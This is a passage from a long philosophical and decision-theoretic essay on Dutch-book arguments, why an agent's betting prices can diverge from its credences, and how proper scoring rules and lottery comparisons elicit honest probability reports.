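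De Finetti published his proof in 1937, in *Foresight: Its Logical Laws, Its Subjective Sources*. He imagined a person who must name a rate $p$ for an event and be willing to exchange $p$ times any sum of money for a ticket worth that sum if the event occurs. An opponent then chooses the sum, which may be negative, so the person doesn't know when naming the rate whether they will be buying or selling. For a complete list of mutually exclusive events, de Finetti showed that the opponent can choose sums that guarantee a win unless the rates sum to 1. The averaging argument above shows that the opponent can't do this when the rates sum to 1. Hájek credits the converse theorem to Lehman and John Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955.

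Hájek also presents the theorem as a game, adapted from Teddy Seidenfeld. The agent announces her probabilities, the opponent sets the stakes, and the agent then receives the payoff from whichever outcome is best for her. The opponent can make her lose if and only if her probabilities are incoherent.

Ramsey and de Finetti wanted different things from these bets. Ramsey was extending formal logic to partial beliefs, and he saw a Dutch book as one symptom of inconsistent preferences. He measured the stakes on his utility scale. He also granted, at least for the sake of argument, that "probability" in physics might mean a frequency. De Finetti thought that all probabilities were degrees of belief, and he wanted a definition that told people how to measure them. Christensen (1996), *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, quotes him as saying that without such a definition, talk of probability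 remained "at the level of verbal diarrhoea".

They agreed that coherence allows many different sets of credences. Ramsey wrote that someone about to draw a ball from an urn may start with any consistent expectations about its color. On his view, the laws of probability determine which other credences must go with a person's initial ones, but they give no grounds for criticizing the initial ones, just as logic gives no grounds for criticizing premises.

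### From the theorem to a rule for belief

The theorem is about prices and payouts, so it can't by itself show that anyone's beliefs are irrational. A defender of the argument has to add some premises:

1. Credences make the matching bets fair. If an agent's credence in a proposition is 0.6, then 60 cents is a fair price for a one-dollar ticket on it.
2. Bets that are fair singly are fair together.
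3. If a set of bets that the agent's credences make fair is certain to lose, the agent has some defect.
4. The defect is in the agent's beliefs.
5. Coherent credences escape it.

Together with the theorem, these premises imply that rational credences obey the probability axioms. Many presentations leave out the fifth premise, which the converse theorem supplies. Without it, everyone might be open to a sure loss, so coherence would offer no protection. Hájek compares the argument without this premise to warning people that they will die if they break some rule, when those who keep it will die too.

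### Money, utility and packages of bets

Ramsey's worry about the uneven value of money counts against the first premise. Hájek mentions someone who needs a dollar for the bus home. Suppose she has only 60 cents, and any sum smaller than the fare is useless to her. Her credence is 0.3 that a certain team will win and 0.7 that it won't. She would sensibly pay all 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the team wins, or for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't, since keeping the money leaves her stranded anyway. Her two prices add up to $1.20, although her credences are coherent.

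An obvious fix is to measure the prizes in utility. Ramsey's method can supply the utilities, but it requires preferences that satisfy his axioms, and those preferences already yield credences that obey the laws of probability. Hájek worries that this makes the Dutch-book argument redundant.

Christensen weakens the premise instead. He argues that a person whose credence is two-thirds need not put up $200 against a bookmaker's $100, since she may be averse to risk or may not value every dollar equally. But her credence still "sanctions as fair" a bet at those odds, other things being equal. This weaker premise concerns the bets her belief justifies, so it holds even when she has a good reason to bet differently. The stranded passenger's credence of 0.3 justifies a price of 30 cents, and her need for the bus explains why she would pay twice that.

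Critics including Frederic Schick (1986) and Patrick Maher (1993) have objected to the step from single bets to sets of bets. The argument needs this step only for the addition law, where the book contains several tickets. A single ticket is enough for the other two axioms. The woman in the earlier example would pay 60 cents for a ticket on $A$ and 50 cents for one on not-$A$. Critics such as Schick argue that these separate prices don't commit her to paying $1.10 for the pair, because she can recognise that it is worth exactly a dollar and refuse.

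Hájek describes two ways a package of bets can differ from its parts. The prizes may affect each other's value, as when two bets each pay half a bus fare, or placing one bet may affect the outcome of another. For example, someone may be confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but less confident about her mood once he bets on Labour, because she hates him betting on politics.

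A defender can set such cases aside and consider an agent who values money linearly and whose bets have no side effects. Owning a ticket on $A$ then changes neither the chance of not-$A$ nor the value of a dollar. If she would pay 50 cents for a ticket on not-$A$ before buying the ticket on $A$, but only 40 cents afterwards, her price has changed for no relevant reason. This is a good reply for ordinary cases, but the argument was supposed to show that every violation is irrational, and Hájek points out that a person's only incoherent credences might concern propositions for which these side effects do occur.

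The step is much less plausible for infinitely many bets. Hájek reports an example from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She can eat any finite number without penalty, but God expels her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Taking each piece is better than leaving it, whatever she does about the others, but taking them all gets her expelled. So Eve can rationally approve each choice and reject the whole set. This is a good reason to limit the betting argument to finitely many events. Ramsey wrote that he had nothing useful to say about infinitely many alternatives and doubted that the mind could contemplate them.

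### Sure losses and sure gains

Most people with incoherent credences will never meet a bettor who can exploit them, and those who do can decline to bet. The mere possibility of a loss is a weak reason to change one's beliefs. Hájek observes that going to Venice makes a painful death there possible, but that is little reason to avoid the city.

Defenders reply that the argument doesn't depend on meeting such a bettor, since anyone can work out the loss from the credences alone. The agent loses money on a Dutch book in every outcome, and the bettor needs no inside knowledge. As Hájek says, even a kindly fool could offer one by accident. By contrast, a bettor who secretly knows who won an election can take money from almost anybody, but his bets would lose if someone else had won.

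However, accepting a certain loss is not always irrational. The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus, and many philosophers hold that they could not have been different objects. In that sense, a bet that they are different is certain to lose. But an ancient astronomer who lacked the evidence could reasonably have taken that bet at long enough odds. A defender of the Dutch-book argument therefore has to restrict its premise to losses that are certain as a matter of logic.

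Even then, the standard is very demanding. Every theorem of logic is true in all possible outcomes, so the axioms require a credence of 1 even in theorems that nobody has proved yet. Ramsey thought that people could be right to partially believe an undecided mathematical proposition, and that an account of good human reasoning must therefore sometimes go against formal logic. Hájek describes the argument's standard of rationality as an ideal for agents that know all logical truths.

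Hájek raised a more surprising objection in *Scotching Dutch Books?* (2005). The woman who would buy tickets on $A$ and not-$A$ for a total of $1.10 would also sell them for $1.10. If someone bought both from her, she would pay out exactly $1 and be certain to make 10 cents. In general, reversing every trade in a Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain, so bets at an agent's own prices can guarantee her a gain if and only if her credences are incoherent. If the possibility of a sure loss counts against incoherence, the possibility of a sure gain seems to count equally in its favor.

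Hájek also suggested an answer, which is to consider bets that the agent regards as fair or better. A coherent agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would buy the two tickets at 55 and 35 cents and be certain to gain 10 cents. But she would never accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, because each bet she accepts has an expected value of at least zero by her own credences, and so does any sum of them. The incoherent woman can still lose for certain. Including better-than-fair bets therefore removes the symmetry. It also describes real trading better, since people who would accept a fair price will normally accept a better one.

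### Is the fault in the beliefs?

A sure loss may still show only that incoherence is imprudent. Hájek reports an example from Christensen in which a "Bayesian Thought Police" tortures everyone whose credences break the laws of probability. The threat of torture would give people an excellent practical reason to be coherent, but it wouldn't show that anything was wrong with incoherent beliefs as beliefs. The same seems true of the threat of losing 10 cents. Ramsey also doubted that consistency is always an advantage, since it may be better to be inconsistent and sometimes right than never right.

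His own account suggests answering the charge by pointing out that it is absurd for choices to depend on how the options are worded. In the parcel example, the ticket on "Monday or Tuesday" pays exactly what the two separate tickets pay together, whatever happens. Yet the woman values it at 60 cents under one description and at 50 cents under the other. The bettor profits from this inconsistency, but it would exist even if no one ever offered her a bet.

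The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt developed the view that the financial loss in a Dutch book illustrates an inconsistency, and that this inconsistency, rather than the loss, makes the credences irrational. For Skyrms, the laws of probability are conditions for evaluating a betting arrangement the same way however it is described. Armendt calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency", or giving the same thing two different evaluations that guide choice.

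The woman may not really be evaluating the same thing twice. Critics of packages will say that she has priced each ticket separately but never the pair. Hájek adds that she may have failed to notice that two descriptions are logically equivalent, rather than contradicted herself. That would be a lapse in logical insight, though perhaps still a lapse by the standards of an ideal reasoner. Susan Vineberg doubts that the double-evaluation reading works for the axiom about certainties. The conflicting evaluation is less obvious there, because the agent sells only one ticket, for 90 cents. The other evaluation would have to be the full dollar at which she values a dollar she is sure to receive.

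Christensen objects that Ramsey's reading misidentifies the fault. Suppose someone is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow. This seems to be a mistake about the weather, but on Ramsey's reading it is fundamentally a defect in the person's preferences among bets. That could be true only if having those preferences were part of having a credence.

Christensen argues that defenders of this reading can't consistently insist on such a link. If a belief is defined by its causal connections to other mental states, these include connections to other beliefs as well as to preferences. For example, the belief that it will rain is connected to the belief that it will rain or snow. A rule against incoherence has a point only if the connections between beliefs sometimes fail. If they can fail, there is no good reason to deny that beliefs can also fail to produce the preferences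 they should.

He also considers a milder version, on which incoherent beliefs would lead to inconsistent preferences in ideal circumstances. He objects by imagining agents who have beliefs about the world but no preferences. Such an agent would surely be mistaken to think rain more likely than "rain or snow", and it seems strained to explain this mistake by the preferences the agent would have if it ever developed any.

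Christensen therefore rebuilds the argument around what beliefs justify:

- A credence justifies regarding certain odds as fair, other things being equal.
- If someone can work out in advance, without any facts about the world, how to use a set of odds to inflict a certain loss, there is something wrong with the odds.
- If a single set of beliefs justifies every one of those odds, there is something wrong with the beliefs.

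The fault is internal to the beliefs, since we can find it without knowing which of them are true. A critic may object that the match between credences and fair odds comes from expected-utility theory, which already assumes the laws of probability. Christensen answers that someone who knew nothing of those laws could still see why a credence of two-thirds goes with odds of 2 to 1. But he admits that his argument is not conclusive and that it draws support from intuitions about rational belief. Vineberg finds "sanctions as fair" too vague and argues that making it precise reintroduces preferences.

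Christensen's version better explains what is wrong with an incoherent belief, but it still relies on the premise about packages of bets. A critic can accept that each price is fair but deny that the combined result of the bets shows a fault in the beliefs. The step from single bets to sets of bets is therefore the hardest part of the argument to defend on either reading.

### The argument from accuracy

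In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), the philosopher James Joyce defended the same laws without using bets, arguing that incoherent credences are needlessly far from the truth. Take credences of 0.6 in $A$ and 0.5 in not-$A$, and measure their inaccuracy by adding the squared errors that the Brier score averages. If $A$ is true, the total is $0.4^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.41$, and if $A$ is false, it is $0.6^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.61$. The coherent credences 0.55 and 0.45 score 0.405 and 0.605, so they are closer to the truth in both cases. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens, provided that the measure of inaccuracy meets certain conditions. Without those conditions, the result can fail. If one adds the absolute errors instead of their squares, both pairs score 0.9 when $A$ is true and 1.1 when it is false. A defender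 of this argument therefore has to explain why some measures of inaccuracy are better than others, much as a defender of the betting argument has to explain why bets that are fair individually are also fair together.

### An agent with no money to lose

A language model loses no money when it accepts a losing set of bets in a prompt, so it can't be criticized as imprudent for accepting them. That criticism could apply to a user who trades real money at the model's prices.

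The reading of Ramsey, Skyrms and Armendt requires evaluations that guide the agent's choices, but these needn't involve money, since an agent can evaluate points in a game or any other outcome inconsistently. The reading would therefore apply to a model only if the model ranked options in a reasonably stable way and acted on the ranking.

Christensen's reading and the accuracy argument can both apply to an agent that has neither money nor preferences. They require only that the agent has credences, because the fault is in the credences themselves. If a model has no credences, stated probabilities of 0.6 for $A$ and 0.5 for not-$A$ are still a poor pair of forecasts, and a user would do better with 0.55 and 0.45. But neither argument would then show that the model was irrational, because it would have no beliefs to correct.

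## Why an agent's bets may not match its beliefs

The Dutch-book argument requires only that credences make certain prices fair, other things being equal, but an experimenter who infers credences from bets needs the agent to actually trade at those prices. A sincere agent that makes no mistakes may still trade at other prices because it dislikes risk or values the prize more in some outcomes than in others. Being offered a bet may also change what the agent expects, or the agent may have to bet more often in the cases where it loses.

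### Risk attitude

An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payout. In expected-utility theory, this happens when each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The woman with $100 and a square-root utility for money is risk-averse, since she would pay at most $43.75 for an even chance of $100.

Her selling price differs from her buying price. If she sells the ticket for $s$ dollars, she ends up with $100+s$ dollars when the claim is false and $s$ dollars when it is true. She is indifferent when

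$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{100+s} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{s} = \sqrt{100},$$

which gives $s = 56.25$. An observer who only sells tickets to her will put her credence at about 0.44, and one who only buys from her will put it at about 0.56. Strictly speaking, she has no betting quotient for this ticket, because there is no price at which she would take either side.

For a small prize of $S$ dollars, the highest price a buyer with credence $p$ will pay, as a share of the prize, is approximately

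$$q \approx p - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,S\,p(1-p).$$

Here $r$ is the Arrow–Pratt index of risk aversion, $-u''/u'$, which measures how sharply the utility curve bends at the buyer's present wealth. For the woman with $100, $r$ is 0.005, so a $10 prize lowers her price by about 0.006 when her credence is one half. The error shrinks in proportion to the prize. An agent that likes risk has a negative $r$ and will pay more than its credence.

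An experimenter can correct for risk attitude by measuring utilities first, as Ramsey proposed, or can reduce its effect by offering small prizes or paying in chances to win a fixed prize. Baccelli (2015) notes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that de Finetti's method worked only for risk-neutral agents. The statistician Leonard Savage's more general 1954 theory allows any attitude to risk, as long as the attitude is the same whatever happens.

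### Prizes worth more in some outcomes

An agent has state-dependent utility when the value of a prize depends on which outcome occurs. Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, sketched the best-known example, in which Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr. Smith is a surgeon, and his wife asks a decision theorist to find out from his bets what he really thinks of her chances.

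Suppose Mr. Smith would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died. Let $A$ be the proposition that she survives, $p$ his credence in it, and $k$ the value of a dollar if she survives relative to its value if she dies. Buying a one-dollar ticket on $A$ at price $q$ gains him $1-q$ dollars if she survives and loses him $q$ if she dies. He is indifferent when

$$p\,k\,(1-q) = (1-p)\,q, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{kp}{1-p}.$$

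If $p = 0.5$ and $k = 2$, the right-hand side is 2, so $q = 2/3$. The decision theorist tells Mrs. Smith that her husband gives her a 2/3 chance, when he actually gives her a 1/2 chance.

Different combinations of $p$ and $k$ can produce the same bets. A husband with a credence of 2/3 that his wife will live, who values money equally in both outcomes, has a quotient of 2/3. So does a husband with a credence of 1/3 for whom a dollar is worth four times as much if his wife lives. Raising the stakes doesn't distinguish the two husbands, because $p$ and $k$ appear in the formula only through $kp/(1-p)$.

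This ambiguity affects every choice Mr. Smith could make, as Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, shows in a short proof. Let $f(s)$ be the prize that an option $f$ gives in state $s$. For any other probability distribution $\pi$ that gives every state some chance,

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) = \sum_s \pi(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{\pi(s)}\,u(f(s))\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is a state-dependent utility. An agent with credences $\pi$ and this utility gives every option the same expected utility as the original agent, so the two always choose alike. One could describe all agents that satisfy Savage's axioms as having the same credences and differing only in what they value. An agent's choices still reveal how it compares prizes within each state, and to that extent they identify its desires much better than its beliefs.

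Savage had two axioms that seem to rule this out. One requires the agent to rank prizes the same way in every state that makes any difference to its choices. The other requires its bets to imply the same ranking of events by likelihood, whatever the prizes are. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's 1963 theory uses lotteries with known chances as prizes and requires the agent to rank them the same way in each state. The known chances make it easier to measure utility within a state, but we can't tell from them whether a unit of utility in one state equals a unit in another. Both theories get a unique credence by assuming that utility is the same in every state.

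Some forms of state-dependence do violate the axioms. In another of Baccelli's versions, Mr. Smith's credence in survival is again one half, but he would become cautious if his wife died, with a square-root utility for money. He can bet on her death or on an event with a 10% chance that can happen only if she survives. With a $100 prize, the first bet is worth $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$ to him and the second $0.1 \times 100 = 10$, so he bets on the less likely event. With a $9 prize, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, and he switches. This breaks Savage's rule that the choice of prize must not affect which event he prefers to bet on. The husband who would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died breaks no rule. Every prize would lose the same share of its value, so he ranks events in the same order whichever prize is at stake.

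In the extreme case, the agent gets no value from any payoff in one of the outcomes. Baccelli imagines a political expert who believes a candidate will win but considers his victory such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she won on it. She will pay nothing for a ticket on his victory, so someone who knows only her bets will conclude that she thinks he has no chance.

Savage replied that Aumann had misdescribed the prizes in such cases. Mr. Smith isn't choosing between sums of money but between outcomes such as "$50 and my wife has died". This is a fair account of what he cares about, but it doesn't fit Savage's theory, which requires options that give the same prize in every state. Such an option would have to give Mr. Smith "$50 and my wife has survived" even in the state where she dies. Baccelli thinks Ramsey's method has a similar difficulty. The method can't represent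 the problem if each outcome already includes the state of the world, because then no outcome can occur in two states. If outcomes can occur in more than one state, the method leaves the original ambiguity unresolved.

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler developed a better reply, which is to measure $k$ separately by asking about hypothetical lotteries. Suppose we ask Mr. Smith to imagine that his wife's chance of survival is one half, and to compare receiving $50 only if she survives with receiving $100 only if she dies. If he is indifferent, a dollar is worth twice as much to him when she lives, so $k$ is 2. Putting this into the formula with his real betting quotient of 2/3 gives $p = 0.5$.

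This solution can't rely on Mr. Smith's actual choices between those lotteries, because the experimenter can't set his wife's chances. Instead, he has to report what he would prefer if he believed something he may not believe. Baccelli argues that every complete solution must go beyond actual choices in this way. Even then, the method can't fully recover a person's credence if nothing would matter to them in one outcome, though it can distinguish that indifference from certainty that the outcome won't happen.

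### When the offer changes the odds

Ramsey noticed that proposing a bet may change a person's opinion, just as putting a charge into an electric field changes the field an experimenter wants to measure. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, turned this remark into a general objection to identifying credences with betting quotients. Their reasoning has four steps:

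1. A betting quotient depends on what the agent would do if it had the opportunity to bet.
2. In that situation, a rational agent would use the credences it had then, after taking the opportunity itself into account as evidence.
3. It would also consider whether the proposition would be true if it bet, because betting can affect the outcome.
4. So the quotient for $A$ need not equal the agent's present credence in $A$.

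The shorter version of the argument, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, states roughly which credence the quotient does match:

$$P(\text{if I bet on } A, \text{ then } A \text{ would be true} \mid \text{I have the opportunity to bet on } A).$$

This equals $P(A)$ if the opportunity to bet is no evidence about $A$ and the bet has no effect on $A$. Otherwise the two can differ. For instance, someone may be 90% confident of falling asleep by midnight but think the chance would be only 50% with money at stake, because they would lie awake trying. They should then pay no more than 50 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if they fall asleep by midnight.

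Bets on an agent's own actions are worse, because the agent may have no stable betting quotient. Suppose a man would rather stay at home than go to a party, and the difference is worth $10 to him. He should buy a $50 ticket that pays $100 if he goes, because he can go and make $50. He should refuse a $5 ticket that pays $10 if he goes, because the $5 gain is less than the $10 that staying at home is worth to him. The price is half the prize in both cases, and neither decision depends on how likely he thought he was to go before anyone mentioned a bet. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn concluded that people have no subjective probabilities for the actions they are deliberating about. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the argument would extend to all of a person's future actions, and people surely have credences about what they will do next year.

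An offer can also change the agent's credence by giving her information. Suppose a woman's credence in $A$ is 0.5, and she thinks a certain stranger is three times as likely to offer to sell her a ticket on $A$ if $A$ is false as if it is true. When he offers to sell, her credence falls to 0.25. If she also thinks he is three times as likely to offer to buy a ticket if $A$ is true as if it is false, an offer to buy would raise her credence to 0.75. She would pay him at most 25 cents for a ticket and sell him one for at least 75, so she too has no price at which she would take either side.

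In *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (2006), Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb were not much concerned about offers that carry information, since the agent still bets in line with the credence it has after the offer. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the experimenter wanted to know the agent's credence before the offer. They also describe an offer that changes the price an agent will accept without changing its credence. A bookmaker asks someone to name a price for a bet on $A$ and says he will decide afterwards whether to buy or sell. This is no evidence for or against $A$, but it suggests that the bookmaker knows something about it, so the other person may reasonably refuse to trade at the price that matches their credence. De Finetti's procedure gives the agent reason for the same suspicion, because an opponent chooses the side after the agent has named a rate.

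A defender of betting quotients can reply that the agent may be disposed to bet at its credence but lose that disposition when someone offers a bet. The agent would then be like a live wire in a circuit with a breaker that cuts the current as soon as anything touches the wire. The wire can conduct electricity, even though testing it removes the ability. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this reply attractive but doubt that a credence can consist in a disposition that is lost so systematically.

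A more modest defence is that bets measure credences without defining them and, like a thermometer, can be accurate within a limited range. Rabinowicz and Eriksson object that no class of propositions is safe, because the offer of a bet could in principle be evidence about anything. This is a serious problem for a general definition of credence, but less so for an experimenter, who can choose the side of each bet with a coin toss, make it clear that nobody involved has inside information, and avoid propositions that the agent can influence.

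### Sleeping Beauty and repeated bets

Bradley and Leitgeb were more concerned about cases in which the agent learns nothing from the offer and still shouldn't bet at its credence. Their main example is the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. If it landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

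Some philosophers, called halfers, answer one half, because she knew she would wake up and has learned nothing new about the coin. Others, called thirders, answer one third, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads.

Christopher Hitchcock defended the thirder answer with a Dutch book in 2004. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty an even bet of £15 on tails. Each time she wakes, he offers her an even bet of £10 on heads. He goes through the same sleep and memory loss as Beauty, so he never knows more than she does. If her credence in heads is one half throughout and she bets accordingly, she loses £5 whichever way the coin lands.

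| Coin | Sunday's bet | Monday's bet | Tuesday's bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −£15 | +£10 | No bet | −£5 |
| Tails | +£15 | −£10 | −£10 | −£5 |

To avoid such losses, Beauty must treat one third as the fair price of a ticket on heads when she wakes. If she pays $q$ for a one-pound ticket each time she wakes, she gains $1-q$ once if the coin lands heads and loses $q$ twice if it lands tails. Over many repetitions she breaks even when $1 - q = 2q$, which gives $q = 1/3$. Betting twice if the coin lands tails has the same effect on the price as a state-dependent prize with $k = 1/2$, because a pound per bet then counts twice as much.

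Bradley and Leitgeb accept that one third is the right price but deny that it has to be her credence. They imagine a bet on a fair coin that has already landed. If it landed heads, someone has replaced all the money with perfect forgeries. Anyone who bets on heads will either win worthless notes or lose real ones, so no odds make that bet worth taking. Yet a person who knows the arrangement and can't tell the notes apart still has no reason to move their credence in heads from one half.

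A further case comes closer to Beauty's. If the coin lands tails, you receive two real offers to bet on heads at even odds. If it lands heads, you receive one real offer and hallucinate another, and you can't tell which is which. Bradley and Leitgeb give a probability of one quarter to each of the four situations you might be in when an offer appears. With a stake of $s$, the expected gain from accepting is

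$$\tfrac{1}{4}(-s) + \tfrac{1}{4}(-s) + \tfrac{1}{4}(s) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0) = -\tfrac{s}{4}.$$

So you should refuse an even bet, although your credence in heads is still one half. They conclude that credence is a guide to fair odds only if the agent is aware of a link between the outcome and the size or existence of the bet.

However, Beauty's situation differs from the hallucination because the offer in front of her when she wakes is certainly real. A hallucinated offer has no payoff, which makes any single offer in that case a bad one. If Beauty's credence in heads is one half, an even bet on heads looks fair when she considers it alone. Bradley and Leitgeb get a loss by adding the value of Tuesday's bet to Monday's, but her decision on one day can't affect what she does on the other. Rabinowicz and Eriksson report a suggestion by Luc Bovens and Rabinowicz that the argument presupposes evidential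 decision theory, on which an agent should take into account whatever its action is evidence for. Accepting now is good evidence that Beauty will accept, or has accepted, on any other waking. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about, so on that theory she should ignore the other bet.

On the causal theory, a halfer's fair price is one half and a thirder's is one third. On the evidential theory, both must count the loss twice if the coin landed tails, which lowers the halfer's price to one third and the thirder's to one fifth. A price of one third could come from either a halfer who reasons evidentially or a thirder who reasons causally. An observer would have to know how Beauty makes decisions to tell which of the two she is.

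Other writers reject Bradley and Leitgeb's diagnosis. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, find their criticism of Hitchcock unconvincing, though they have their own worries about his argument and offer a new Dutch book in support of one third. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* also denies that credences and betting odds differ here, but defends the halfer by arguing that being open to a Dutch book doesn't make her irrational. It cites a 2006 result by Joseph Halpern that a thirder can be exploited too. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, agrees that the two differ, and argues that this happens when agents don't know where or when they are and may occupy several of the possible positions in turn. He suggests that betting odds, rather than credences, guide rational action in such cases. If he is right, an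 experimenter could predict Beauty's bets perfectly and still not know her credence.

### Varying the stakes, the prize and the offer

An experimenter can test for these distortions by changing one feature of the bet at a time, because each distortion affects the price differently.

| Source of mismatch | Smaller stakes | A different kind of prize | A different offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | Price moves toward the credence | Price changes if utility for the new prize is more or less curved | Selling price is above buying price |
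| State-dependent value | No change if value is linear within each outcome | Quotient changes if $k$ changes | Buying and selling prices agree |
| Information in the offer | No change unless the stakes are also informative | No change unless the prize is also informative | Price depends on who offers and which side they take |
| Control over the outcome | Agent may stop accepting at the same odds | Agent accepts if the gain outweighs the cost of acting | A bet on the opposite outcome may also be attractive |
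| Extra bets when the agent loses | No change | No change | Price depends on how many bets count in each outcome |

Checking for coherence can detect some of these problems but not state-dependent value. The risk-averse woman would pay $43.75 for a $100 ticket on a claim and the same for one on its negation. The total is $87.50 rather than $100, which shows that something other than credence is affecting her prices. Mr. Smith's quotients, 2/3 for his wife's survival and 1/3 for her death, sum to 1 and stay the same at any stake and with any honest bookmaker. If the experimenter replaced the money with a donation to a charity and his quotient for survival fell to 1/2, this would show that the value of at least one of the prizes depends on whether she survives, but his bets could not show which prize.

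## Scoring rules, lottery comparisons and other ways to reward an accurate report

Ramsey's procedure needs a series of choices to measure one credence. Many experimenters instead ask for a probability directly and pay according to how close it is to the outcome. This works only if an honest answer earns the most, and some natural-looking payment rules reward dishonest answers.

### Proper and improper scores

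A scoring rule assigns a score to a reported probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its actual credence. The squared error behind the Brier score has this property. For an agent with credence $p$ in a proposition that reports $q$, the expected error is

$$\begin{aligned} p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 &= q^2 - 2pq + p \\ &= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p). \end{aligned}$$

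The report affects only the first term, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. Small exaggerations raise the expected error only slightly. At a credence of 0.7, the expected error is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.22 for a report of 0.8 and 0.30 for a report of 1.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. Its expected value is $p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$, and the slope, $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = p$. So it is proper too, but its penalties have no limit. With natural logarithms, giving 99% to a false claim scores −4.6, giving 99.9% scores −6.9, and giving 100% scores minus infinity.

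Absolute error, the plain distance between the report and the outcome, looks just as reasonable but is improper. Its expected value is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + (1-2p)q.$$

At a credence of 0.7, the expected absolute error of a report $q$ is $0.7 - 0.4q$, which falls until $q$ reaches 1. Honestly reporting 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. Anyone trying to minimize this error does best to report 1 if their credence is above one half and 0 if it is below.

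Scoring rules differ in the bets they contain. Suppose the score is one minus the squared error. Raising a report from 0.6 to 0.7 then raises the score from 0.84 to 0.91 if the proposition is true and lowers it from 0.64 to 0.51 if it is false. This is equivalent to buying a ticket for 0.13 that pays 0.2 if the proposition is true, since the buyer gains 0.07 or loses 0.13. The price is 65% of the prize, so the ticket is worth buying at any credence above 0.65.

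Raising the report from $q$ by a tiny amount $dq$ is the same as buying a ticket with a prize of $2\,dq$ at a betting quotient of $q$. A report of 0.7 is the same as buying every ticket with a betting quotient below 0.7 and refusing the rest, as an agent with a credence of 0.7 would want to do. Under the logarithmic score, the tickets have the same range of betting quotients, but the prizes are much larger for quotients near 0 and 1. Under absolute error, every ticket costs half its prize, so an agent with a credence of 0.7 wants all of them and reports 1.

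A score is equivalent to a set of bets, so anything that distorts betting also distorts scores. Suppose an experimenter pays one dollar minus the squared error to someone who has no other money and whose utility is the square root of the money they have. If that person's credence is 0.7, they maximize expected utility by reporting about 0.65. Risk aversion pulls reports toward 0.5, and for years experimenters blamed it for the cautious reports they often saw.

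### Paying in chances instead of money

A lottery comparison avoids this problem by using a single prize:

1. The experimenter offers a choice between the prize if $A$ is true and the same prize with a known chance $r$, such as the chance of drawing a marked ball from an urn.
2. The experimenter varies $r$ until the person switches from one option to the other.
3. The value of $r$ at the switch is the person's credence in $A$.

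If the prize is $W$, the difference in expected utility between the two options is

$$[p\,u(W) + (1-p)\,u(0)] - [r\,u(W) + (1-r)\,u(0)] = (p-r)\,(u(W)-u(0)).$$

If the prize is better than nothing, the choice depends only on whether $p$ is larger than $r$. The woman who would pay only $43.75 for an even chance of $100 still switches at exactly one half.

The experimenter can also ask for the switching point $q$ directly, draw $r$ at random between 0 and 1, and then give the person the lottery if $r$ is above $q$ and the bet on $A$ otherwise. Economists call this the stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. The person's overall chance of winning is

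$$qp + \int_q^1 r\,dr = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+p^2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(q-p)^2,$$

so an honest report is best. This is the squared-error score again, with payment in chances of winning.

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, reached the same result with a different method. Their rule pays a fixed prize if the error in a report is smaller than a randomly generated number. With squared error, a report of $q$ wins with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the proposition is true and $1-q^2$ if it is false. The published version, *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, adds that the method can work even for people who don't maximise expected utility, as long as they prefer a higher overall chance of the prize.

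These methods still assume that the prize is worth the same whether or not $A$ is true. A bet on his wife's survival pays Mr. Smith only if she lives, but the lottery might pay him after her death, when money would be worth half as much to him. If his credence in her survival is one half, he therefore doesn't switch to the lottery until $r$ reaches 2/3, the same wrong answer that his bets gave.

The person must also believe that the known chance is $r$, and must not prefer known chances to unknown ones simply because they are known. Someone with that preference switches too early for both $A$ and its negation, so the two resulting probabilities add up to less than 1. The offer must carry no information about $A$, and the person must have no influence over it. With a random draw, the person must also combine two stages of chance correctly.

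### When people see the payoffs

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized rule on students after telling them the right answer. In each of ten rounds, a computer selected a red or a blue urn. The experimenters told the students the chance that it was red (20, 30, 50, 70 or 80%), then asked them how likely it was to be red. The prize was $8. The experimenters counted any answer other than the announced chance as false.

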